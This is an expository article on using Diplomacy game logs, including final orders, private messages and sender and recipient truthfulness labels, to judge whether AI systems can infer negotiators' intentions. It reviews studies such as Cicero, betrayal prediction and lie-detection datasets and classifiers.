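# Diplomacy game logs as a test of whether AI can infer what each negotiator wants

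## How Diplomacy is played and what a game log records

Diplomacy is a strategic board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and first sold it in 1959, and people have since played it in person, by post, by e-mail and on websites. Each turn the players negotiate, then write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the random assignment of countries at the start is the only element of chance.

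AI researchers took up Diplomacy because it mixes planning with persuasion and deceit. The best-known result is Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it played online against people. Online games also leave a written record. Outsiders to most negotiations hear what people say but never learn what they wanted. A Diplomacy log records each promise and the order that followed it, and some research logs also include what the player had planned beforehand or which messages the player marked as lies. Researchers can therefore check an AI system's guesses about a negotiator against evidence rather than other guesses, though the strength of that evidence depends on what the log contains.

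### The rules

The map has 75 regions of land and sea, called provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players go by the name of their power, so "Germany agrees" means the person playing Germany agrees. A power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Six powers begin with three centres and three units, Russia with four of each, and the remaining twelve centres belong to nobody. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. More often nobody reaches 18, and the game ends in an agreed draw or at a set date, when a scoring rule determines the result.

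Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. After negotiating, each player writes one order per unit: to hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. A centre changes hands only if a foreign unit occupies it at the end of a Fall turn. The powers then build or disband units to match the number of centres they control. The standard rules forbid talk while players decide on retreats and builds, so players make the retreats and builds in the log without further negotiation.

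The support rule makes Diplomacy a social game. Every unit has a strength of one, and a province has room for only one unit. If two units of equal strength move to the same empty province, neither gets in, and a lone unit can't dislodge another lone unit that holds its ground. A second unit can break the tie by giving support, which adds one to the first unit's strength, but the supporting unit can't move that turn. In the rulebook's simplest example, a French army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy with support from a French army in Gascony, and the German army in Burgundy has to leave because it is outnumbered two to one. An attack on the supporting unit can cancel its support, even if the attack fails. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), a unit in Marseilles is supporting a move when Italy attacks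 it from Piedmont. The attack cancels the support, and the supported move ends in a standoff.

A player's own units can support each other, but each player starts with only three or four and has several neighbours to watch. Sending two against one rival leaves something else undefended, and the rival can support its own units in reply. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, observe that a lone player often lacks the units to back up an attack, and Bakhtin and colleagues likewise write that players often cannot make progress alone. Anthony and colleagues go further, writing that the game's design stops anyone from winning without help. People also play a "no-press" form without messages, in which players can help each other only through their orders.

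Another player's unit can supply the missing strength, and players spend most of the talks seeking this support. Their promises aren't binding, and an order that breaks one is still valid. Because all orders are revealed at once, each player has to guess what the others will do before committing, and Anthony and colleagues add that opponents can exploit a predictable player. A sensible player will therefore sometimes vary their moves on purpose, so an observer's best possible prediction of the next move may be a set of probabilities.

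### One turn in Scandinavia

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran games between Cicero and human players to measure how well the program communicates. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they explain their method with one exchange. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea between Norway, Sweden and Denmark. England tells Germany that it can take St. Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden, and promises, "I will support you there." Germany agrees.

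In the game's notation, Germany's order under the bargain is F Ska–Swe and England's is F Nwy S F Ska–Swe, where F means fleet and S means supports. Suppose an unsupported Russian fleet is in Sweden, as one is after the first year of the rulebook's sample game. The German fleet could not dislodge it alone. With England's support, the German fleet takes Sweden, and the Russian fleet must retreat or disband. But the German fleet can also reach Norway, Denmark or the North Sea, and only Germany knows where it is going until the orders are revealed.

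Suppose Germany's final order sends its fleet to Sweden. Germany has kept its word, but England persuaded Germany to make the move only if Germany had previously planned something else. Wongkamjan and colleagues count England as persuasive if Germany's pre-negotiation plan, the orders it recorded before any messages that turn, sent the fleet to the North Sea. If the plan already sent it to Sweden, the fleet would have gone there anyway, and England contributed only the extra strength. Even if the plan changed, England may not have been the cause, since France might have made the same suggestion earlier.

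In the treacherous ending, Germany orders its fleet to Norway, attacking the English fleet that was supposed to be helping it. This may change nothing on the board. A lone German attack fails because the English fleet still defends its own province with a strength of one while giving support. Both fleets would then be where they started, and someone who compared only the positions before and after the turn could miss the betrayal. Comparing the written order with the message reveals a broken commitment, an action that a player promised but left out of their final orders.

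It is harder to tell when Germany decided to break its word. It may have lied in the message, or it may have agreed in good faith and changed its mind after hearing from Russia. If its plan before negotiating already sent the fleet to Norway, that would suggest a lie. The order may also have been a mistake, since the rulebook makes a mistaken order stand if it is legal. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a player may falsely claim a mistake afterwards to cover a betrayal.

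In the Denmark ending, the German fleet turns back to defend against France, and Germany does not tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues classify this as a broken commitment too. They accept that Germany may not have meant to deceive England, but England chose its own order relying on the agreement, and Germany left it with a false belief. England's support now has no effect, because support for a move does not become support for anything else when the move is not ordered. French fleets near Denmark would make a defensive motive plausible but would not prove it, because a Germany that never meant to help England would write the same order.

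England's order is also evidence. If the log contains F Nwy S F Ska–Swe, England very probably believed Germany, since it gave up a fleet's move that turn to give this support. This holds in all three endings.

### Intention, aim and stake

"What Germany wanted" can mean several things, and the Denmark ending is a convenient place to pull them apart.

A player's *intention* at a given moment is the set of orders they plan to submit. The definition includes the moment because intentions change during a turn. At the deadline, Germany intends to move the fleet to Denmark, but before the talks it may have planned to enter the North Sea, and halfway through them it may have planned to enter Sweden. The final orders record only the last of these plans.

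An *aim* is a result that a player pursues over several turns. Germany's aim here is to contain France. Going to Denmark is one way to do that, but in another position attacking a French fleet might work better. Different aims can also lead to the same order. A Germany with no quarrel with France might make the same move just to have the fleet closer to home.

A *stake* is what a player stands to gain or lose from an outcome, or from another player's choice. Suppose that Germany owns Denmark, has left it empty, and faces a French fleet next door in the Helgoland Bight. If the French fleet is in Denmark at the end of a Fall turn, Germany loses the centre, and with it the right to one unit. Germany can prevent this by ordering its own fleet to Denmark, even if that fleet doesn't get in. An unsupported French attack and the German move would meet in a standoff, Denmark would stay empty, and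 an empty centre remains with its last owner. In Spring the same French move would not yet take the centre, because Germany would have the Fall turn to drive the fleet out. Germany could have the same intention and aim in both seasons, but its immediate stake is one centre larger in Fall.

A player's order can also affect what other players gain or lose. Depending on what Germany chooses, Russia may lose Sweden and England may waste a fleet's turn. Correctly predicting that the German fleet will go to Denmark doesn't show whether the predictor understands these stakes.

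### Twenty-one conversations

In the games Cicero played, players could negotiate only through private, one-to-one messages. Seven players make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Each player belongs to six of them, so no player can read the other fifteen conversations. The number of pairs falls as players drop out, and four survivors make six pairs.

Face-to-face negotiation is less restricted. The 2008 rulebook describes private groups of two or three as well as public announcements, and Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023) allow groups of any size up to all seven players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets language models play the game and send messages to any subset of the players or to everyone. Seven players can form 120 different groups of two or more, so a log from such a game is hard to interpret unless it lists the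 recipients of every message.

Because messages pass only between two players, England sees its own exchange with Germany during the Scandinavian turn but not what France is telling Germany. If France has just threatened Denmark, England's only evidence is the position of the French fleets. Russia, the target of the plan, doesn't know about it until the orders are revealed. Players try to fill such gaps by asking each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give "Did Turkey talk to you?" as a typical message, and Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, treat sharing information about a third player's moves as a distinct negotiation tactic. Such information is secondhand, and the player sharing it has an interest in what the listener orders next.

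A researcher reading the log can see all 21 conversations, which no player could. An AI system that reads them all has an easier job than England did, so a high score is poor evidence that it would have understood Germany from only the messages England sent and received. Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero's language model only what a player would see, the messages between its own power and the other six.

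### The layers of a log

The term "game log" covers records that differ greatly in how much of the game they include. The table separates the layers of these records by who can see them during the game and where researchers can find them afterwards.

| Layer | Who sees it during play | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Board position and centre counts | All players | Any complete log |
| Final orders | Their author until the deadline, then all players | Any complete log |
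| Messages | Sender and recipient; everyone, if public | Games played through a system that stores text |
| Pre-negotiation plans | Their author | Research datasets only |
| Truthfulness labels | The player who makes the mark | Research datasets only |
| Post-game survey answers | Nobody, since they come later | Research datasets only |
| Private notes | Their author | Experiments with language-model players; human players' notes seldom reach a log |
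| Final score | All players, at the end | Any complete log |

The public layers of a game log are the most complete and the least ambiguous. Orders follow a fixed notation, so a program can tell who supported whom and who attacked whom, and Niculae and colleagues used them to identify friendships and hostilities. Messages are plentiful but belong to the people who wrote them. The website webDiplomacy removed personal details before giving Meta the text of about 40,000 games, and Meta agreed not to publish the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this archive does not record what anyone planned to do.

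Researchers collected the other layers by asking players for them. Wongkamjan and colleagues had human players enter their planned moves before each round of talks. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected truthfulness labels by routing every message through a bot. The bot held each message until the sender had marked it as truthful or a lie, and the recipient then marked whether it seemed truthful. After the game, the researchers also asked players whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them. These answers reflect hindsight, unlike labels made when a message was sent, but only the survey covers a betrayal as the player understood it, across many messages and turns.

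Private notes come closest to a running record of what a player wants. Duffy and colleagues' software gives each language model a private diary, a list of goals, and a rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The human games in these studies have no comparable record. Players recorded plans and marked lies each turn, but could explain their larger purposes only in free-text survey answers. An observer therefore has to infer most of the human players' aims and stakes from the other layers of the log.

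## Submitted orders as evidence of intention

Final orders are the best-preserved evidence of what a player meant to do, and researchers often treat them as conclusive. Wongkamjan and colleagues, for instance, write that they know players' intended actions once the players submit their moves, and they focus on interpreting the messages. The argument for this view is that players have every reason to submit the orders they actually want. An order commits a unit for a whole turn, so a careless one can hurt the player's position, and nobody else can read it before it takes effect, so it can't fool anyone in the meantime. Orders are also written in a fixed notation that a computer can read, so researchers can recover them exactly.

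### Cost, secrecy and notation

If Germany's fleet goes to Sweden, it can't also block a French fleet from Denmark, but Germany could promise that fleet to England, Russia and France in three private conversations. According to the theory of costly signals, people should trust a signal more when faking it takes more effort or risk. The theory fits orders better than messages, because a player who submits an order they don't want has to accept the result. Li and colleagues apply it to messages, arguing that detailed talk about moves qualifies because it takes analysis and carries strategic risk. In their data, players who talked more about moves tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.24), but that doesn't show the talk was honest, since a convincing false plan can win centres too.

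What a player gives up by issuing an order depends on what else the unit could have done. A player who orders a fleet to support a neighbour gives up a lot if the fleet is on a threatened coast but may give up nothing if it has no enemy in reach, and the order looks the same in the log either way.

Orders are secret when players submit them, which removes the usual motive for lying. A lie works by changing what others do, and nobody can respond to an order they haven't seen, so Germany gains nothing this turn by ordering a move it doesn't want. But the six other players study the orders once they become public, and Germany may choose an order partly for the impression it will make before the next turn. This motive disappears only when no turn remains. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, so a player writing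 orders for Fall 1908 had no later negotiations in that game to consider.

Order notation leaves little room for misreading, but promises come in ordinary English, so comparing the two requires translation. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to turn messages into a formal representation of the moves discussed, and compared those moves with the final orders. When they checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, roughly half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it had found 71% of the real ones. They attribute the false alarms partly to errors in translating complex English. The program also missed promises that name no move, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

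Archives of orders contain errors and gaps. For *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony and colleagues replayed a large collection of human games in their own software. In the first 20 games they checked by hand, they found units in places that didn't match their orders, or similar errors. Some turns had no recorded move. Under the rules, a unit without an order holds its position, so a replay can show a hold that nobody chose. Li and colleagues excluded games in which the website had received no moves from a player, a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to treat orders as choices.

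### Five hard cases

*A later message changes the plan.* In the Denmark ending of the Scandinavian turn, Germany may have meant its promise to England and changed course after a threat from France. Time stamps showing that the threat came after the promise help a little, but Germany might have planned to go to Denmark all along. Plans can change many times in one turn. Cicero recalculated its planned orders whenever it sent or received a message, and submitted the latest version. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they decided against using final orders to label what earlier messages meant, because senders may lie or change their minds.

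A player may enter the wrong order by mistake, such as sending a fleet from Edinburgh to the Norwegian Sea instead of the North Sea. Even if such mistakes are rare overall, they can mislead a researcher who studies betrayal, because they make up a larger share of the orders that contradict a promise. Suppose players make 1,000 promises about their orders, deliberately break 40, and break another 10 by entering the wrong move. Mistakes then account for 1% of the orders but a fifth of the broken promises.

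*The order is a feint.* Even an honest attack may not show where a player expects to end up. When an Italian army in Piedmont attacks Marseilles to cancel a unit's support, Italy may expect to stay in Piedmont. A feint is also meant to mislead another player. In the first Spring, Russia and Turkey can each order a fleet into the Black Sea, where the two moves block each other and both fleets stay at home. They might do this as rivals who both want the Black Sea, or as allies who want Austria to think they are fighting. In either case both players intended the orders they wrote, and someone who reads hostility into those orders may be making the mistake that the players hoped Austria would make. A researcher has an advantage over Austria because the full log may contain the messages in which the allies arranged the clash.

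A support order shows that one player chose to help another that turn, but it isn't always the "unequivocal evidence of friendship" that *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* describes, because a player may give support only to look loyal. If England plans to attack Germany next year, it has a good reason to support Germany this year, since a trusting Germany will leave its coast unguarded. England gives up nothing by doing this if its fleet had no better move to make. It may also benefit directly, because a Germany that takes Sweden makes an enemy of Russia and has less to spare for its own defence. Even a long record of support doesn't rule out betrayal. In Niculae and colleagues' data, a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, and pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more still had a 23% chance of betrayal.

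Players with different aims can write the same order. When two players move to the same empty province and block each other, they may be competing for it. They may also be allies who have agreed to keep it empty, a tactic that players call bouncing. Niculae and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases from the orders, so they didn't count such a clash as hostile. How far an order favours one aim over another depends on the probability that a player with the first aim would write it, divided by the probability that a player with the second would. If both would write it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the order is no evidence either way. A similar problem arises when players vary their moves on purpose. If Germany in effect tosses a coin to choose between Sweden and Denmark, the log shows which move it made but not how likely each move was.

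In all of these cases except the mistyped order, the player planned to submit the order in the log. An order that a player entered is therefore very strong evidence of what that player intended at the deadline. It doesn't show when the player formed the intention, so it can't establish on its own whether an earlier promise was a lie. It also rules out some aims (a Germany that sends its only northern fleet to Sweden is not trying to enter the North Sea that turn) but usually leaves several possible.

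### Betrayal in 249 games

Niculae and colleagues defined friendship and betrayal entirely through orders, so their study shows how much a researcher can learn from orders alone. They collected games from two websites where a season of play lasted nine days on average. After removing non-standard games, unfinished games and administrative messages, they had 249 games with 145,000 messages. Half of the games had more than 515 messages.

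In their scheme, an act of friendship is an order supporting the other player, and an act of hostility is an unambiguous attack, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting one of that player's enemies. They counted two players as established friends after at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support spanning at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between acts. Such a friendship counts as a betrayal if it ends in at least two hostile acts. The player who attacks first is the betrayer and the other is the victim. If both attack in the same season, the pair counts as two betrayals.

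They then paired each betrayal with a friendship that had lasted about as long, had reached a similar point in the game, and never ended in betrayal. *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) lists 250 betrayals and 250 lasting friendships. Because young friendships break more often than old ones, a program could otherwise have predicted betrayals from a friendship's age without learning anything about language.

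Niculae and colleagues focused on the language players use before a betrayal. In one exchange, Austria answers Germany's offer of support with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then immediately invades German territory. The researchers asked whether such conversations contain warning signs while the two players are still helping each other, and they measured only messages sent before the last friendly act.

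The two sides' messages were unbalanced in friendships that later ended in betrayal. Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in the matched friendships did. Future victims used more words about planning, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their betrayers did. The two players also sent unequal numbers of messages. Betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims over the friendship as a whole, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09). Words expressing opinion, accusation or suspicion made no significant difference.

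These cues were weak predictors, though better than chance. Niculae and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted, and tested it on games it had not seen. It classified 57% of the seasons correctly, compared with 52% for always answering "lasting". Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for uninformative guesses and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.14.

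They also trained a classifier to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, using only betrayals of friendships that had lasted at least four seasons. These target seasons made up 14% of the total. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.31, which combines the share of flagged seasons that were correct with the share of target seasons it caught. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. Its Matthews coefficient was 0.17, also better than chance. Of its false alarms, 39% came within two seasons of the last friendly act. As the break approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. A victim's increasing use of planning words was also a warning sign.

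Niculae and colleagues write that the classifier picked up signals the players had missed. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the human players scored at chance as a result of how the dataset was built. Nobody asked the victims what they expected. The researchers inferred from a victim's continued support that the victim suspected nothing, but players may support an ally they distrust because the alternative is worse. And if a player sees an attack coming and strikes first, the dataset labels that player the betrayer.

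Because the players' thoughts aren't available, all the labels come from what players did later. If Austria attacks Germany in 1906, the scheme marks the seasons before the attack as part of a betrayal, including seasons when Austria may have been entirely sincere. The language cues could then come from a friendship already going wrong rather than from a plan to end it. Niculae and colleagues offer two explanations for the change in politeness. A betrayer who has planned the attack may use politeness to deceive, or a player who keeps receiving impolite requests may come to value the friendship less and attack sooner. In the second case, the player had no hidden intention to reveal until shortly before the attack. It is possible that an intention to betray can leak through language, as they conclude, but the labels can't be used to distinguish this from the second explanation.

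An apparent attack may also be a move that both players agreed to. In one of the paper's sample sentences, a player tells an ally, "We can trade centers as much as we like after that." The orders look the same whether a player enters an ally's centre by agreement or invades it. Requiring two hostile acts probably removes some of these cases, but a researcher would need to read the messages to be sure.

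Outside researchers can't use the public data to check whether a particular attack broke a particular promise. Niculae and colleagues released the 500 friendships under an open licence, with the powers involved, a record of who supported or attacked whom each season, and measurements of each message such as its length, politeness and sentiment. Anyone can rerun the prediction task with this data. But to protect the players' privacy, the release leaves out the full texts and shuffles the order of the messages within each season and the words it does include.

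### The webDiplomacy archive

For Cicero, Meta obtained a far larger collection from the website webDiplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in all, or about 320 per game with dialogue. The other two-thirds are useful for learning how people move, but they contain no promises to compare with the orders. Meta's data also included the length of the turns, the scoring system and a rating of each player's skill. These details matter when interpreting an order, since a five-minute negotiation leaves less time to change a plan than a two-day one, and a scoring rule can make a small gain worth a betrayal.

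The messages were private conversations, and language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. webDiplomacy used an automatic process to remove personal details, and it caught all of them in a check against 100 games redacted by hand. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, only the paper's authors may access the messages, for that research project only, and the messages cannot be released publicly.

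Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) offered successful applicants access to more than 40,000 games and nearly 13 million messages. Applicants had to belong to an accredited academic institution or a non-governmental organisation, and to submit a research plan with results expected within a year. The call was open from 15 November 2022 to 24 February 2023. A week after it opened, Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the public announcement of the Diplomacy-playing program, made the code available to anyone but required researchers who wanted the data to submit a proposal.

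At least one outside group got access through Meta. Wongkamjan and colleagues, led from the University of Maryland, thank the company for more than 40,000 webDiplomacy games. Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, instead licensed 4,000 games with messages directly from webDiplomacy's administrator and published their results in December 2025.

It is unclear whether Meta still accepts applications. A May 2026 copy of Meta AI's *Request for Proposals* page, which lists all of its calls, still had the Diplomacy call under "Open Proposals" more than three years after the deadline, but the page may be out of date. The Carnegie Mellon licence is the most recent known case of outside access, so a new research team would probably do better to approach webDiplomacy directly.

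## Truthfulness labels from senders, receivers and outside annotators

Final orders can show that a player broke a promise, but not whether the player meant it when making it. Only that player knows, so Peskov and colleagues had senders label the truthfulness of all 17,289 messages in the study's 12 games. The players also let the researchers publish the anonymised conversations, so anyone can read the messages alongside their labels, which isn't possible with the webDiplomacy archive.

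### Collecting the labels

Players submitted orders on Backstabbr, a website that runs Diplomacy games, and talked through the researchers' bot on the chat service Discord. The bot asked senders whether each message was truthful or meant to deceive. For guidance, players had a definition from a 1966 philosophy article by Frederick Siegler: a person who lies typically says something they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. By this definition, honest mistakes and sincere promises that the sender later breaks aren't lies.

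The bot accepted only two answers because players had to label every message, and Peskov and colleagues wanted to keep the task simple. They acknowledge that people would rather report degrees of deception. They asked players to mark any message that mixed truths and lies as a lie, reasoning that a liar can use the truth as cover.

There are good reasons to expect honest labels. Lying is part of the game, and Peskov and colleagues argue that online players are happy to admit to it, unlike lawyers giving depositions or people on dating sites. Payment may also have helped. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and the winner, or the players who shared a draw, received another $24. A further $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the recipient believed. This prize gave liars a reason to mark their lies, since unmarked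 ones didn't count, but also a reason to mark doubtful cases as lies or tell lies that served no other purpose. Peskov and colleagues kept the prize small to discourage this, monitored the games, and found that nobody marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies. None of the bonuses rewarded recipients for spotting a lie.

### What a sender's label adds to the orders

Some lies cannot be checked against the players' orders. In one game, Germany won Austria's trust with an invented story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine.

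A label also helps with timing. In the Denmark ending of the Scandinavian turn, the orders couldn't show whether Germany lied to England or changed its mind later. If Germany had marked its agreement as a lie, it was already insincere when it wrote the message. If it had marked the agreement as truthful, it presumably changed its mind afterwards. (Researchers later collected lie labels in 24 games between people and Cicero as well.)

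The labels are most useful for vague promises of alliance, which name no move to compare with an order. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, mistakenly titled *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, includes an example. In Spring 1901 Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey. Turkey agrees and suggests that both keep out of the Black Sea, and Russia accepts. Russia marked both of its messages as lies, but Turkey marked them as truthful. By Fall 1902 Turkey is asking Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea, and by Fall 1905 Turkey has no supply centres left. The labels show that Russia was insincere from its first message, before any unit had moved, while the orders alone could not reveal this until Russia's first unfriendly move.

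But they don't show what Russia was planning, because the offer would get the same label whether Russia had already decided to attack Turkey or was still undecided. Russia may have made the same offer to Austria and been waiting for the better reply. It later apologised to Turkey for the attack, calling it "an especially hard choice", and marked that message as truthful. If the choice really was hard, Russia may still have been undecided in 1901, and may have marked its offer as a lie because it promised more commitment than Russia felt.

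### What the label leaves out

Each label covers a whole message, and some messages run to paragraphs. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one in which Russia tells Turkey that it will probably move its army from Moscow to Warsaw, with support from Silesia, and could attack Austria the turn after. Russia marked this as a lie. The false part could be the move, the support or the plan against Austria. If the final orders show the army going to Warsaw with that support, Russia probably lied about Austria, and a researcher who only compared promises with orders would have found nothing wrong. If the army goes somewhere else, Russia probably lied about the move, but its remark about Austria could still be true. A program trained on the labels has the same problem, because they don't identify which words were false.

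Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted the dataset's 842 lies by type. They counted 286 lies about moves, 28 cases of feigned trust or loyalty, 27 false excuses and 24 cases of withheld information. They put another 459, more than half of the lies, in a category called "other", so the sorting doesn't show what kind of falsehood those senders had in mind. The counts add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unaccounted for.

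Players can also deceive each other with true statements. Suppose England truthfully tells Germany that France was asking about Denmark yesterday, but leaves out that France has since agreed to stay away. Germany now expects an attack that isn't coming. England hasn't lied by Siegler's definition, because it said nothing false, but the bot asked whether a message was meant to deceive, and this one was. Peskov and colleagues also count strategic omissions as deception. The 24 cases of withheld information suggest that some players applied this wider standard, but nobody knows how many similar messages other players marked as truthful, so a "truthful" label is weaker evidence of good faith than it appears.

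### How well recipients spotted lies

The recipients' labels are more direct evidence of trust than the continued support that Niculae and colleagues had to rely on. In one game, Italy falsely told each of the other four surviving players in 1907 that it would accept a five-way draw. They marked its messages as truthful despite its record of deception, and Italy then attacked Austria and knocked it out. Recipients marked more than 90% of the messages in the dataset.

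Peskov and colleagues named each of the four combinations of the two labels. A truthful message that the recipient takes for a lie is a "Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The table shows how many of 2,475 messages from the two games set aside for testing fall into each combination. The paper gives the counts for lies, and the counts for truthful messages follow from its total and its F1 score, explained below.

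| | Recipient marked it truthful | Recipient marked it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it truthful | Straightforward: about 2,144 | Cassandra: about 124 |
| Sender marked it a lie | Deceived: 165 | Caught: 42 |

Peskov and colleagues write that humans spot 88.3% of lies. This must be a slip, because recipients caught only 42 of the 207 lies, or 20%. The figure matches the share of all messages, truthful ones included, that recipients marked correctly, which is (2,144 + 42) / 2,475.

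Recipients' 88.3% accuracy was lower than they would have scored by marking every message as truthful. About 8% of messages in the two test games were lies, so that approach would have been right 92% of the time without catching a single lie. Recipients did worse because they marked about 124 truthful messages as lies. Lies were rarer in the full dataset, at about 5%, so marking everything as truthful there would be right about 95% of the time.

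Researchers avoid this problem by scoring the lies separately. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really were lies, here 42 of 166, or 25%. *Recall* is the share of lies that the recipients flagged, 42 of 207, or 20%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is low if either number is low. The recipients scored 22.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Marking every message as truthful would score 0, and marking every message as a lie would score about 15, so the recipients did better than either strategy, but not by much.

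The 22.5 figure may understate how well people can detect lies. Nobody paid recipients to be accurate, and a player may mark a message as truthful and still leave a unit at home in case it isn't. According to Peskov and colleagues, players tended to miss lies that promised long-term alliances or came with long apologies, and did better with lies they could check by asking a third player.

### Programs trained on the labels

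In 2020, Peskov and colleagues trained several programs on nine of the twelve games, tuned them on one, and tested them on the other two. The simplest counted words, including those on the lists from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*. The best was a neural network that also used the earlier messages in the conversation and the difference in supply centres between the two players. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truthful messages, was 57.2. Recipients scored 58.1, and always answering "truthful" would have scored 47.8. The program caught 38 of the 207 lies, the recipients caught 42, and both missed the same 137. Peskov and colleagues conclude that the program predicts lies nearly as well as human players, which is correct, but those players caught only about a fifth of the lies.

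Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 pick out the lies in 915 messages from the same data, all to or from one game's winner. GPT-4 then criticised and revised the choices. The revised answers reached a lie F1 of about 30, compared with 25 for the messages' recipients and 32 for the 2020 program. The prompts included information about orders as well as the conversations, which may have given the models evidence that the recipients lacked. Banerjee and colleagues ran these tests in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

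*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 60 from a very small program, about three points above the 2020 result. Macro F1 is an average, so the gain doesn't show how much better the program is at finding lies. The method treats every message not marked as a lie as unlabeled. This is an odd choice for a dataset in which senders had to label every message, though it would make sense if players left many of their lies unmarked. Anyone reusing the data should also check how the files record the labels, because "true" means truthful in the published files, but Kuwar and colleagues describe it as meaning a lie.

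In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues look at who would benefit from a lie. They use part of Cicero that estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves. For each proposal, they calculate what the listener would gain if the speaker kept the bargain, what the listener would lose if the speaker broke it, and what the speaker would gain if the listener went along. A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, about 19 in every 20 messages it flagged were lies (a precision of 0.95). Precision doesn't measure how many of the 80 lies it found, and a program can achieve high precision by flagging only a few blatant cases. The calculation also needs a proposal about particular moves, so it couldn't be applied to Russia's opening offer of an alliance, which mentioned none.

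### Labels from people outside the game

Someone outside the game can't reliably tell whether a sender was sincere, so Peskov and colleagues asked the players. An outsider can more easily label what a message does, such as proposing a move or offering reassurance, but a reassuring message gets the same label whether or not the sender means it.

Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, labelled the conversations from Peskov and colleagues' games, covering more than 10,000 messages by their count. Annotators marked whether each sentence discussed the speaker's moves, the recipient's moves or another player's moves, gave reasons, or was friendly. To keep deception from affecting the results, the researchers gave them only sentences from messages that the sender had marked as truthful. The researchers later used programs trained on these labels to label the whole dataset,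 including messages marked as lies.

The annotators often disagreed. In the first round, five crowd workers labelled each sentence. Pairs of workers agreed 75% of the time on the "reasoning" label, the only one that met the researchers' standard. Five trained annotators with master's degrees in linguistics then labelled 6,000 sentences for the other categories. Their agreement ranged from 73% for the recipient's moves to 90% for other players' moves.

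The 90% agreement is inflated because only about 10% of sentences discussed another player's moves, just as the rarity of lies inflates the accuracy of someone who never suspects one. Two annotators who each answered "yes" at random that often would agree about 83% of the time, mostly by both saying "no". Agreement on friendliness was lower, at 79%, but random answers would have agreed only about 55% of the time, so the annotators probably judged friendliness more consistently than they judged whether a sentence discussed another player's moves.

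These labels barely helped predict whether a recipient would trust a message. Adding all of them to the best program without them raised its F1 score for finding distrusted messages from 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale of 0 to 1. The program with the labels was 94% accurate, but always predicting trust would have been about 96% accurate, because recipients distrusted only about 4% of messages. In a separate statistical model, friendliness and talk about the speaker's own moves were associated with slightly less trust. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that such messages offer the recipient little of use, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

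They had more success in predicting which of two players in a conversation would finish with the higher score. Their best model was right 79% of the time, but it also used the players' current scores and who wrote to whom. Using only who wrote to whom gave 64% accuracy. A player who is already ahead is likely to finish ahead, so the result is weak evidence of what either player intended.

Li and colleagues replaced most of the human annotators with a language model. Their December 2025 study divides the earlier categories into eight tactics, including compliments, apologies and reassurance. Three of the study's authors labelled 128 messages as a reference standard. Agreement was measured with Gwet's AC1, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is more reliable than the usual alternatives when one answer is much more common than the other. Agreement among the three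 authors was 0.678. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, came closest to their judgments when its prompt included both instructions and examples. The researchers describe the models' agreement with the three authors as moderate on average, and the crowd workers' agreement as clearly lower.

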